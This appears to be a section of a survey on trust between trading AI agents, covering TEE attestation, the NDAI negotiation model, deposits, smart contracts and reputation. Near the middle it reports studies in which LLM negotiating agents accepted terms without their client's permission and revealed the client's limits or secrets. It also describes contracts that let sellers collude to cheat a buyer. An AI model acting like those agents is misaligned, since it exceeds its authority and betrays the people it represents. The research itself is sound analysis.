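Physical attacks are much harder in a guarded data centre, so several proposals add evidence of who holds the machine to the attestation report. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the TEE's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component certified by the cloud provider. They argue that a cloud provider can serve as a disinterested third party because it would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own machines.

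TEE Anchor is simpler. An organisation signs a certificate listing the unique identification number of each chip it manages. The buyer checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the chip number in the report is also in the certificate. If an attacker copies the certificate and presents it with a report from a machine at home, the numbers won't match. Extracting the key from the attacker's own chip doesn't help, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to that chip.

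In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 ms, while reports from a Trusted Platform Module take 300 to 550 ms. TEE Anchor also works across manufacturers. Intel's ownership certificates cover only Intel chips, and a similar AMD scheme is mainly for registered cloud providers. Another project, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, but its members must verify each machine, for example by visiting it, and vote on whether to add it.

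Sakurai argues that proof of custody also makes the channel attacks described earlier less dangerous. When the client's data reaches a different machine running the same approved program, harm follows only if someone can physically attack that machine.

A certificate shows who manages a machine but not whether they guard it well. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways around a data centre's security, including dishonest staff, tampering before delivery and access compelled by a government.

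Imamura recommends having the machine hosted by a neutral third party with no reason to attack either side. In the running example, a seller hosting the machine could forge a report and skimp, while a buyer hosting it could steal the seller's secret program. A cloud company with no stake in the trade has less reason to do either.

### Why more operators help and hurt

Instead of trusting a single operator, agents could have several run the same program and compare the results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that this strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy. A false result goes unnoticed only if every operator reports it, but any one operator can leak a secret that all of them hold.

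Suppose each operator has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest and able to break its own TEE.

| Operators | Chance that all are dishonest | Chance that at least one is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With five operators, a false result is very unlikely to go unnoticed, but the chance of a leak has quadrupled. If the operators disagree, the buyer knows something is wrong but may not know which result to believe. Using the same chip for every operator also makes the risks less independent, because one flaw can affect them all.

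Repetition is expensive too. In the running example, having two operators each provide full service would cost 8, reducing the joint gain from 6 to 2. Three would cost 12, more than the service is worth. Splitting the secret so that no operator holds all of it can restore secrecy, but it slows the computation.

### The chip maker, the operator and the law

The agents have to trust the chip maker to design the chip well, fix flaws and protect its own secrets, however many operators they use. Sakurai notes that the maker knows each chip's attestation key or the secret from which it derives. A maker could misuse this knowledge to sign false reports for machines it had never sold. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which do not encrypt memory, Amazon is both the operator and the source of the attestation key, so a user has to trust one company for everything.

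The chip maker and the operator must also obey the law where they do business. The Ritual engineer's essay, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives the example of national security letters, with which the US government can demand records and forbid the recipient to tell its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. A demand for records is less intrusive than an order to tamper with a machine, but the engineer speculates that a government able to compel both companies could get encrypted data from the operator and the decryption keys from the chip maker.

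The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She thinks the technology should aim to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, not to remove the need to trust the operator. That may be enough for a buyer and seller who trade a service worth 10, but it would not be enough for two countries negotiating over territory if the chip maker and the operator both answered to one of them.

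## Negotiating inside protected hardware

A TEE can also host both sides of a negotiation, such as the sale of an idea. Each side sends in an agent, and the agents can show each other things that neither side would reveal in the open.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, identified the problem with such sales, now known as the disclosure paradox. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until receiving it, and by then the buyer no longer needs to pay. Full property rights in information would solve the problem, but Arrow thought no law could provide them, because using an invention reveals part of it and employees take what they know to other firms.

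A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) protects an inventor only if they can detect a breach and prove it in court. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose in *NDAI* to replace NDAs with AI agents running in a trusted execution environment (TEE). They give the example of John Harrison, a clockmaker who revealed his marine chronometer to claim a public reward and then spent decades trying to collect it.

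### Released with payment, or deleted

In the model, an idea's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the inventor knows it. The inventor can earn only a fraction α of that value by exploiting the idea alone. If the idea is worth 0.8 and α is 0.4, the inventor can earn 0.32 alone.

Without protection, the buyer can use whatever the inventor reveals and pay nothing. If the inventor revealed half of the idea, the other half would earn it only 0.16. It therefore reveals nothing, and the buyer does not invest. A TEE changes this as follows:

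1. Each side decides whether to delegate to an agent in the TEE. If either refuses, they are back to the unprotected case.
2. The inventor gives its agent the idea, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
3. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent reveals the idea. The buyer's agent assesses it, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together. If either walks away or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

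The buyer now gains nothing by refusing to pay. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gains from the deal equally. Here the deal adds 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 to what the two sides could earn without it, so each side gains 0.24 and the price is 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56. In general, the inventor gets a share (1 + α)/2 of the idea's value.

| | Inventor gets | Buyer gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
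| No protection, nothing revealed | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| No protection, everything revealed | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deal inside the TEE | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

This is a practical form of the conditional disclosure described earlier, with deletion replacing a promise not to exploit what the other side has shown. It doesn't remove all private information, though, because the buyer's agent can inspect the idea but not α. If the inventor convinced the agent that α was 0.6, the price would rise to 0.64.

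The model also assumes that the buyer never invests in an idea it has not seen. Without that assumption, the hardware would be unnecessary with these numbers. The average idea is worth 0.5 and no inventor can earn more than 0.4 alone, so the buyer could offer 0.45 for any idea without seeing it, and every inventor would accept. In practice, such an offer would attract people with worthless ideas, so the assumption is reasonable. But a TEE adds less value if the buyer has another way to keep those people out.

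An inventor could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show selected facts about the idea. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer would have to know which facts to ask for. A buyer that sees proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Just learning that something is possible can also be valuable. They point out that news of the Manhattan Project's first controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

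### Forgetting as a commitment

The arrangement depends on the buyer's agent forgetting what it does not buy. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) had already simulated a market in which LLM buyers read passages from research papers, bought some and forgot the rest. GPT-4 was about 17% more likely to buy only the passage that best answered its question if it could read the passages first instead of just their titles. The simulation enforced the forgetting. In a real market, attestation could show sellers that the buyer's program deletes what it does not buy.

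An agent can also profit from forgetting. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) shows this with a shop that sees the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is the same on both days and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shop will remember the first visit, it charges 0.30 on the first day. On the second, it charges 0.60 if the customer bought and 0.30 if not. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if its value is at least 0.60, so the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shop that provably forgets the first visit can charge 0.50 on both days and earn an average of 0.50.

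### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

TEEs can be broken, so the idea stays secret only if breaking them would cost more than an attacker could gain. Stephenson and colleagues suggest using secret sharing to split the idea among several TEE providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it.

Let p be the probability that someone detects any one provider's breach, independently of the others, and suppose that a single detection exposes the whole group. The group then escapes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and each member gets an equal share of the idea's value ω. Otherwise, each pays a penalty C. Collusion does not pay if

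(1 − p)ᵏ ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) C.

Multiplying by k and dividing by (1 − p)ᵏ gives the most valuable secret the providers can protect:

ω ≤ k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) C / (1 − p)ᵏ.

The main text of *NDAI* misprints the first inequality, but its final formula is correct. If p = 0.5, one provider can protect a secret worth C. Three providers escape detection one time in eight, so they can protect a secret worth 3 × 7/8 ÷ 1/8 = 21 times C. Adding providers helps because each one gets a smaller share of the secret's value and runs a greater risk of detection.

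A detection rate of one half is optimistic. Stephenson and colleagues estimate p at 0.005 and assume that a breach requires three of five providers to collude. They also assume that larger conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the chance of detection from 1.5% to 4.4%. They put C at $7.5 billion, assuming a detected breach would cost a provider all its future profits from confidential computing. The limit is then only 0.138C, or about $1 billion. Without the extra attention it would be about $340 million, and a single provider could protect only $38 million.

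Even these figures may be too high, because the formula includes only the providers as possible attackers. A dishonest employee or an outsider with the cheap equipment described earlier could also attack, and has no such business to lose.

An inventor whose idea exceeds the limit can still sell part of it, provided the idea can be divided. If the limit were 0.5, the inventor in the example could sell that much for 0.35 and exploit the rest alone for 0.12, earning 0.47 in total, still more than 0.32.

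Stephenson and colleagues recommend that governments encourage the use of TEEs, perhaps with subsidies. Some of them have commercial ties to the technology. Their affiliations include Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain companies, and Flashbots and Teleport, which develop systems that use TEEs.

### How good the agents must be

The model also allows for mistakes. Suppose the buyer's agent tries to pay the agreed share but makes a random error of up to E in either direction. The inventor's agent rejects any underpayment, so half of all deals fail. Overpayments go through, but the buyer can limit them by capping the budget at the price of the most valuable possible idea.

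If the inventor's share is 60%, the buyer gains on average as long as E is below 0.4 without a cap, or 0.6 with one. In the example, where the share is 70%, the cap raises the tolerable error only from 0.30 to about 0.36. Stephenson and colleagues find that a buyer with a cap can tolerate errors as large as twice the highest price, but only if the inventor's share is below 6/11, which requires an inventor who could realise less than an eleventh of the idea's value on their own. With a share of 70%, the buyer would lose an average of 0.07 per negotiation from errors that large.

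A buyer can also use the cap to bargain. If its agent cannot pay more than 0.35, the inventor in the example would still do better to accept 0.35 than to earn 0.32 alone. The buyer would miss out on ideas worth more than 0.875, because their inventors can earn more than 0.35 alone. The inventor could respond by revealing less of the idea or by insisting on seeing the budget first.

The same arrangement works for the running example if the service produces information, such as a written report. The program holds the buyer's payment of 6 while the buyer's agent inspects the report. If the agent accepts it, the program releases the report to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise, it returns the payment and deletes the report. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects a good report with probability b and wrongly accepts a skimped one with probability a. Full service earns the seller 6(1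 − b) − 4 on average, and skimping earns it 6a − 1. The seller therefore delivers in full if a + b is at most 1/2 and b is at most 1/3, as when the agent makes each mistake a fifth of the time.

LLM agents also make mistakes that a budget cap cannot contain. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated client. Of the agreements they reached, 48% involved a breach of duty to the client, such as accepting terms without permission or revealing a secret. Depending on the model, they told the other side their client's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu ran the models with little or no reasoning, and stronger models would probably do better.

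A TEE does not prevent this kind of disclosure, because the other side's agent is inside it too. If an inventor's agent admitted it would take 0.32, the price could fall from 0.56 to just above 0.32. In Liu's benchmark, a simple rule-based negotiator secured 70% of the available gain, but none of it after Liu added one sentence stating its limit. The scripted opponent took more advantage of such admissions than current LLMs do. Liu also gave one model a guard written in ordinary code, which stopped nearly all its unauthorised deals but none of its disclosures.

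### How LLM agents respond to attestation

An LLM agent computes in the same way inside a TEE as outside it, so it can learn about its surroundings only from the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent and answered a buyer's agent that had asked for full technical details. The instructions summarised the argument of *NDAI* and left the agent to decide how much to reveal. There were four conditions:

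- **No protection:** the instructions said that the agent was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak.
- **Claim only:** the instructions said that it was in a TEE.
- **Passing attestation:** the agent received the same claim and had to call a tool, which reported a valid attestation.
- **Failing attestation:** the tool reported that the attestation had failed.

Bottazzi and Park simulated the attestation instead of using a real TEE. They ran every model five times on each of ten inventions in each condition, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much of the secret each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

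| Model | No protection | Claim only | Passing attestation | Failing attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
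| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. A passing attestation barely changed the average because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Seven models revealed more than after the bare claim, and three revealed less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually revealed nothing after a pass, which may reflect how they handle tool calls rather than how much they trusted the result.

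In the *NDAI* model, an inventor's agent should reveal everything when protected and nothing otherwise. A sound guarantee doesn't help if agents misjudge the evidence for it, and these language models erred in both directions. Suppose the value of the 0.8 idea is spread evenly over its details. Claude Opus 4.6 would reveal only a quarter of the idea after a valid attestation, so a deal would add 0.12 instead of 0.48. GPT-5.2 would reveal 44% of the idea after a failed attestation. If the buyer used that 44% without paying, the inventor could earn only 0.18 from the rest, compared with 0.32 if its agent had revealed nothing.

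The scores measure trust imperfectly. Bottazzi and Park scored only the agent's first reply, and a careful negotiator might hold back details at that stage even in a safe place. They regard the models' response to the bare claim as partly gullible, but the claim was in the agent's own instructions, which it normally has reason to believe.

The experiment grew out of a pilot with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then move simultaneously. The secrets were the players' plans. Bottazzi and Park expected protected talks to produce more alliances, but LLM players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. The researchers suspect that the players did not recognise the protection, though they did not test this in the pilot. Deleting every unsuccessful conversation may also have removed the informal talk from which alliances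 grow.

People may confide in an AI system without any hardware guarantee. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In one group, after each pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides confidentially and proposed a revision that took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals mostly added terms about payment, timing and the transfer, and 73 left the price unchanged. By then the participants had little to lose by being open, because neither side could use what it learned to change the price without the other's consent. They were in a safer position than an inventor who has to reveal an idea before agreeing on a price.

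Inventors can use ordinary software, rather than a language model, to check the attestation report before the software hands over the idea. They can then instruct the agent to disclose everything. Bottazzi and Park did not test such instructions. They told the agent to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak.

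## Deposits and automatic contracts

Proofs and attestation reports can expose a seller that skimps, but exposure does no harm to a seller that will never deal with the buyer again. A deposit, also called a stake, gives the seller something to lose. The seller hands over money before the trade, gets it back if its work passes inspection, and otherwise forfeits it. The buyer doesn't have to know the seller's type or find the seller afterwards, because someone else already holds the money.

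### How large a deposit must be

Suppose an inspection catches a skimping seller with probability q and wrongly condemns an honest one with probability f. In the running example, a seller with a deposit of B expects to earn 2 − fB from full service and 5 − qB from skimping. It therefore delivers in full if

(q − f)B ≥ 3.

If q is 0.5 and f is 0.02, the deposit must be at least 6.25. On average, an honest seller loses it once in fifty deals, which costs 0.125 per deal and leaves a profit of 1.875.

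The same reasoning applies to fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that both kinds of error weaken deterrence and that wrongful penalties also drive honest people out of an activity. Here, an honest seller takes part only if its average loss is at most 2.

| Situation | q | f | Smallest deposit | Honest seller's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.50 | 0.02 | 6.25 | 0.125 |
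| Half as many inspections | 0.25 | 0.01 | 12.50 | 0.125 |
| Skimping harder to spot | 0.10 | 0.02 | 37.50 | 0.75 |
| Skimping very hard to spot | 0.05 | 0.02 | 100.00 | 2.00 |
| More wrongful penalties | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

In the last two cases, an honest seller earns nothing. If f is more than 40% of q, no deposit can both deter skimping and keep honest work worthwhile.

Halving the number of inspections doesn't harm an honest seller on average, because wrongful penalties become rarer too. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a government can save money by inspecting less and fining more. But an agent cannot forfeit more than it has. If the seller can raise a deposit of only 4, it expects 1.92 from full service and 3 from skimping, so it skimps. That deposit would be enough only if inspections caught at least 77% of skimpers.

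A seller with little money can still trade if someone holds the buyer's payment until after the inspection. The seller then risks losing the price of 6 as well as its deposit, so it needs to deposit only 0.25 of its own money. But if the buyer inspects the work and receives whatever the seller forfeits, the buyer gains 6.25 by rejecting good work. To remove this incentive, either someone else must judge the work or the forfeited money must not go to the buyer.

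Deposits also tie up capital. A seller with 100 open deals must lock up 625 to earn less than 190. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that the seller could have lent or invested this money. If the lost return is high enough, a larger deposit can make defection more tempting, because honest trading keeps the seller's money locked up.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

An escrow company, a trading platform, a program in protected hardware or a smart contract can hold the deposit. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* that no private key controls a smart contract's account on the Ethereum blockchain, so only the program's code can move the money. Every step needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if someone misses it, because otherwise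 an agent that stops responding could lock up everyone's money forever.

A smart contract can make payment conditional on a cryptographic proof. The buyer deposits 6, and the contract pays the seller if a valid proof arrives by the deadline and refunds the buyer otherwise. Many services have no such proof, so the contract must rely on someone's judgement of the work, and that judgement determines q and f.

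### How skimping comes to light

One way to detect skimping is to have two sellers do the same work and compare the results. Another is to audit a random sample. A contract can also accept every result provisionally and allow anyone to challenge it for a limited time.

*TAO* (2025) combines audits with challenges to check the output of neural networks. The check has to allow for honest rounding differences, so it misses some fraud. If users challenge 25% of false results, random audits cover another 30%, and the check misses a tenth of the fraud it examines, then q is 0.55 × 0.9, or about one half. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, uses detection probabilities between 0.33 and 0.67 for one type of check. With f at 0.02, the running example would need a deposit of 9.7 at a detection probability of 0.33 and 4.6 at 0.67.

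Challenge periods are common in optimistic rollups, services that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post the results there. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, describes how they work:

1. The operator posts a deposit and a result.
2. For seven days, anyone who posts their own deposit can challenge the result, and the main blockchain settles the dispute.
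3. If the challenge is wrong, the challenger loses its deposit. If it is right, the challenger gets half of the operator's deposit and the system destroys the rest.
4. If nobody challenges the result, the operator collects its fee and its deposit.

Destroying half ensures that an operator cannot avoid the penalty by challenging itself under another name.

The period is long because an attacker might be able to keep challenges off the blockchain for a while. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* examines a cheaper attack, in which a cheating operator bribes the people who assemble blocks to leave out the challenger's moves. A long period protects against such attacks but delays payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends dispute and cancellation periods for AI agents' high-value agreements, but warns that these periods work only at human speed.

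### Why checkers stop checking

A challenge period helps only if someone checks the results. Suppose a checker can inspect the seller's work for 0.25, always reaches the right verdict, and receives half of any forfeited deposit. With a deposit of 6.25, the checker earns about 3.13 for catching a seller who skimps, so checking pays only if the seller skimps at least 8% of the time. If the seller never skimped, the checker would stop checking, and the seller would then start to skimp.

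In equilibrium, the seller skimps 8% of the time and the checker inspects 48% of the work. Doubling the deposit halves both figures, but no deposit eliminates skimping, a problem researchers call the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that if checkers can report only whether a result is right or wrong, no reward scheme has an equilibrium in which worker and checker are both certain to be honest.

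The problem is worse when cheating could bring in far more than the deposit. Landis considers an operator that could steal 24 times its deposit, and a checker whose costs are a twenty-fourth of the deposit. By the reasoning above, the checker inspects 96% of results and the operator still cheats on one in twelve. In Landis's own solution, the operator cheats about 30% of the time, but at that rate the checker would profit from checking every result, so the solution is not an equilibrium. Landis is still right that some cheating persists.

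*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) concludes that checkers need rewards for checking, or penalties for not checking, whether or not they find fraud. The buyer could plant faulty results 8% of the time, which would make checking worthwhile even if every seller were honest. The buyer would in effect pay for the checking through rewards for finding the planted results, which would average 0.25 per result. Landis warns that checkers might then inspect only the operators they expect to plant errors.

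*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes testing the checkers instead. A rollup's result is the top fingerprint of a Merkle tree. The contract occasionally picks a checker at random and requires it to submit the two fingerprints just below the top, which it can calculate only by processing the transactions. A checker that doesn't answer in time loses part of its deposit. In Lee's model, penalties under $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1% of results are enough to keep everyone checking. But the right answer is the same for every checker, so one could calculate it and share it with the others.

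### Collusion by contract

Dong and colleagues designed a way to check computations by paying two cloud companies to do the same work. Their "Prisoner's contract" sets the companies against each other.

Suppose the buyer in the running example hires two sellers for 4.5 each, since paying each of them 6 would cost more than the service is worth. Each seller posts a deposit of 15. The buyer accepts the results if they match. Otherwise, an arbiter repeats the computation for a fee of 10. The seller that cheated loses its deposit, of which 10 pays the arbiter and 5 goes to the honest seller.

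| | Seller 2 delivers | Seller 2 skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 delivers** | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5, −16 |
| **Seller 1 skimps** | −16, 5.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |

In the bottom right cell, the sellers have agreed on the same false result, so the buyer doesn't notice the cheating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the sellers cooperate by cheating the buyer. Each seller does better by delivering, whatever the other does, so the buyer gets an honest result. In general, the deposit must exceed the cost of the work plus the arbiter's fee, which is 14 here.

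Like any other agents, the sellers can escape their dilemma by binding themselves. In the Colluder's contract, one seller pays the other a bribe of 1, and each deposits 21, which it loses if it alone fails to submit the agreed false result. A seller that betrayed the other would now earn 5.5 but lose at least 21. So both skimp, earning 2.5 and 4.5 instead of 0.5 each.

The buyer could offer a larger reward for honesty, but the sellers could then raise their stakes. Dong and colleagues avoid this race with a Traitor's contract, which rewards a seller for reporting the collusion while appearing to go along with it:

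1. The seller waits until the other has signed the Colluder's contract, then reports the plan to the buyer.
2. It signs the Colluder's contract and submits the false result, so it keeps its stake of 21 and the bribe.
3. It also gives the buyer the correct result separately.
4. The arbiter finds that both public results are false. The buyer compensates the seller that reported the plan and adds a reward.

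The traitor earns 6.5, more than the 4.5 it would get from colluding quietly, while its partner loses 17. A seller that foresees this will not propose collusion. A seller that makes a false report loses money, because anyone reporting collusion must put up the arbiter's fee and loses it if nobody cheated.

On Ethereum in 2017, running each of these contracts cost less than $1. But the method depends on an honest buyer, an arbiter that can repeat the work, and a task that always gives the same answer. It also assumes that the two sellers have separate interests, because neither will betray the other if one owner secretly controls both.

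Deposits and smart contracts enforce cooperation within a cartel as well as they protect a customer. The Colluder's contract uses the same tools as the Prisoner's contract, and under it the sellers' joint gain rises from 1 to 7 because the buyer loses 9 instead of gaining 1. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* notes that attackers who don't trust one another can use smart contracts to pool their money against a rollup, whereas an honest challenger receives none of the funds it protects. The Traitor's contract works by making the cartel's members unsure of one another, and the same approach could break up an agreement that benefits everyone.

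### Promises to pay for cooperation

Agents can also reward cooperation directly. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 1 for cooperating, neither gains by defecting, because a player that defects while the other cooperates gets 3 − 1 = 2, the same as from mutual cooperation. Neither player can do better by changing its promise.

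This does not work in every prisoner's dilemma. In an example from *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000), two players can each contribute to a shared good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each. Each player gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4.

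A player can promise the other slightly more than 1 for contributing, and contribute nothing itself. The other then contributes because it would otherwise get 0, and the player that made the promise keeps almost 3. Each player can secure this much whatever the other promises, because it can cancel an unwanted promise by promising to return the money. They therefore cannot settle on both contributing and getting 2 each, and no outcome gives both players 3. Jackson and Wilkie show that such promises can lead to an inefficient outcome even in a game that has an efficient equilibrium without them.

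The difficulty is that each player can change the payoffs without the other's consent. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, consider a vote in which any player can cancel all the promises. In the example above, each player would promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. If either promised anything else, the other would cancel the promises and both would get 0, so neither has a reason to change their promise, and both contribute. The same method can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, provided that every player prefers it to some equilibrium of the original game.

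Geffner and colleagues consider such a veto unrealistic, because it lets players cancel one another's binding contracts. They prove that making promises in small steps works almost as well. Suppose a project would earn one player 10 and cost the other 3. The first player could promise to pay the second 1 at a time until the total reached 6, leaving them with gains of 4 and 3. The promises continue only while both agree, and each step is too small for either player to turn the game to its own advantage.

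A smart contract can require mutual acceptance by taking effect only after everyone has signed, as the Prisoner's contract does. This helps only if agents cannot also make binding promises elsewhere on their own. *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2016) finds that negotiated contracts lead two players to efficient outcomes, but that in larger groups where players can stay out, some may do so to benefit from the others' agreement without contributing.

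### Commitment devices in use

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that blockchains are a good place to test theories of cooperation, because people there already use programs to make binding promises with real money at stake. The researchers work for organisations that build or invest in such systems, but much of their paper is about how they fail.

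Some agent has to decide the order in which a blockchain processes transactions, and it may see other agents' trades before they execute. If it sees a large purchase coming, it can buy just before and sell just after at a higher price. The contracts execute exactly as written, but this mediator has used its position to take part of the gain.

Sun and colleagues also report that most real systems monitor and penalise defection instead of proving it did not happen. This works badly if defection is occasionally very profitable. They cite a case in which attackers exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss. In the running example, a deposit of 6.25 deters a seller that would gain 3 by skimping. If the seller could sometimes gain 1,000, the deposit would have to be about 2,083.

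Developers have since proposed many standards for AI agents that use blockchains. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for registering agents' identities and past conduct, and another in which a council of agents answers a question. Council members post deposits, and they submit sealed answers so that they cannot copy one another. Of the 13 standards written specifically for AI agents, only two are final, although developers already use some of the drafts.

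An automatic contract also carries out mistakes automatically. Xia and colleagues mention that the lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million because of an error in how it received outside data. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blockchain can record a task, a payment condition and a dispute procedure, but cannot determine whether an AI agent reasoned correctly. In the warehouse example, a smart contract can hold the seller's deposit, but someone still has to inspect the floor.

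## Reputation in repeated dealings

A seller that expects more business has something to lose even without a deposit. Suppose that after each deal in the running example, the buyer and seller deal again with probability d. The buyer pays 6 each time as long as the seller has always delivered in full. If the seller ever skimps, the buyer never pays again.

### How much future business is enough

A seller that always delivers full service expects to earn 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d). One that skimps earns 5 and then nothing. Full service therefore pays if 2/(1 − d) is at least 5, so d must be at least 0.6. At d = 0.6, the buyer and seller make 2.5 deals on average, and future deals are worth 2d/(1 − d) = 3 to the seller, the same amount it would save by skimping. At d = 0.9, future deals are worth 18, so the prospect of losing them deters skimping as much as a deposit of 18 would, without the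 seller having to raise the money.

The buyer's threat to refuse payment is credible because, once the seller has skimped, the buyer expects it to skimp again and is better off not paying.

If the buyer notices skimping only half the time, the seller saves 3 for certain and loses its future business with probability one half. Full service then pays if

3 ≤ 0.5 × 2d/(1 − d) = d/(1 − d),

so d must be at least 0.75, or an average of four deals. In general, if the buyer notices skimping with probability q, d must be at least 3/(3 + 2q). False alarms raise the threshold too. If the buyer also wrongly condemns 2% of honest work, it rises from 0.75 to about 0.77, and some honest relationships end by mistake.

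A milder punishment wastes less. At d = 0.9, if the buyer always notices skimping and refuses only the next two deals, a seller who skimps loses 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, which is more than it saves. A higher price also helps, because it makes each future deal worth more to the seller. At a price P, the seller delivers if d is at least 3/(P − 1), which is 0.75 for a price of 5 and 0.43 for a price of 8.

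### The folk theorem for repeated games

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that if two players can see each other's past actions and care enough about the future, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff are equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game. With three or more players, the result needs a further condition that lets the group reward those who carry out punishments.

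When a player deviates in their two-player construction, both players switch for a fixed number of rounds to the actions that hold the other's payoff down. If either refuses to take part, a new punishment begins. James Friedman had earlier proved a weaker result with a simpler punishment, in which the players play an equilibrium of the one-off game forever after. The buyer's refusal to pay is a punishment of this kind. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the same method sustains cooperation if 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d), which holds when d is at least 0.5.

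Like the folk theorem for programs, this one allows too many outcomes to predict which one the agents will reach. At d = 0.9, the buyer and seller could settle on any price from about 4.33 to 10, or on no trade at all. If the buyer never pays and the seller would always skimp, neither gains by changing alone, however likely they are to meet again. Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the agents expect it of each other.

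### Imitating a reliable seller

Cooperation breaks down if everyone knows which deal is the last, by the same backward reasoning that stops agents from exchanging secret shares when the last round is known. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for most of a game of known length. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a small amount of private information can explain this.

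The trading example shows how it works. Suppose a seller will make exactly two deals, with different buyers, and the second buyer will know how the seller treated the first. Half of all sellers are reliable. With only one deal, the buyer would refuse, because it needs a 60% chance of full service. With two deals, there is an equilibrium in which the first buyer pays:

1. In the first deal, a skimper imitates a reliable seller two-thirds of the time. The chance of full service is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6, so the first buyer expects to gain 2.33.
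2. After full service, the second buyer thinks the seller is reliable with probability (1/2)/(5/6) = 60%. It is indifferent between paying and refusing, and pays 60% of the time.
3. A skimper earns 5 if it skimps at once. If it delivers first and skimps later, it expects 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5, so it is willing to do either.

With k deals left, a buyer pays if the chance that the seller is reliable is at least 0.6ᵏ. If only one seller in a hundred is reliable, the buyer pays as long as at least ten deals remain. In a series of 100 deals, a skimper would deliver in full in the first 90 and become increasingly likely to skimp after that.

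Kreps and colleagues study the prisoner's dilemma, where both players are tempted to defect. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other can play only tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If a selfish player defects when tit for tat would have cooperated, it reveals its type, and both players then defect until the end. A selfish player therefore imitates tit for tat until the end is near. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length. With the payoffs used here and a 10% chance of tit for tat, the most efficient equilibria have no defection before the last 83 rounds. This bound is loose, and the true number is probably much smaller.

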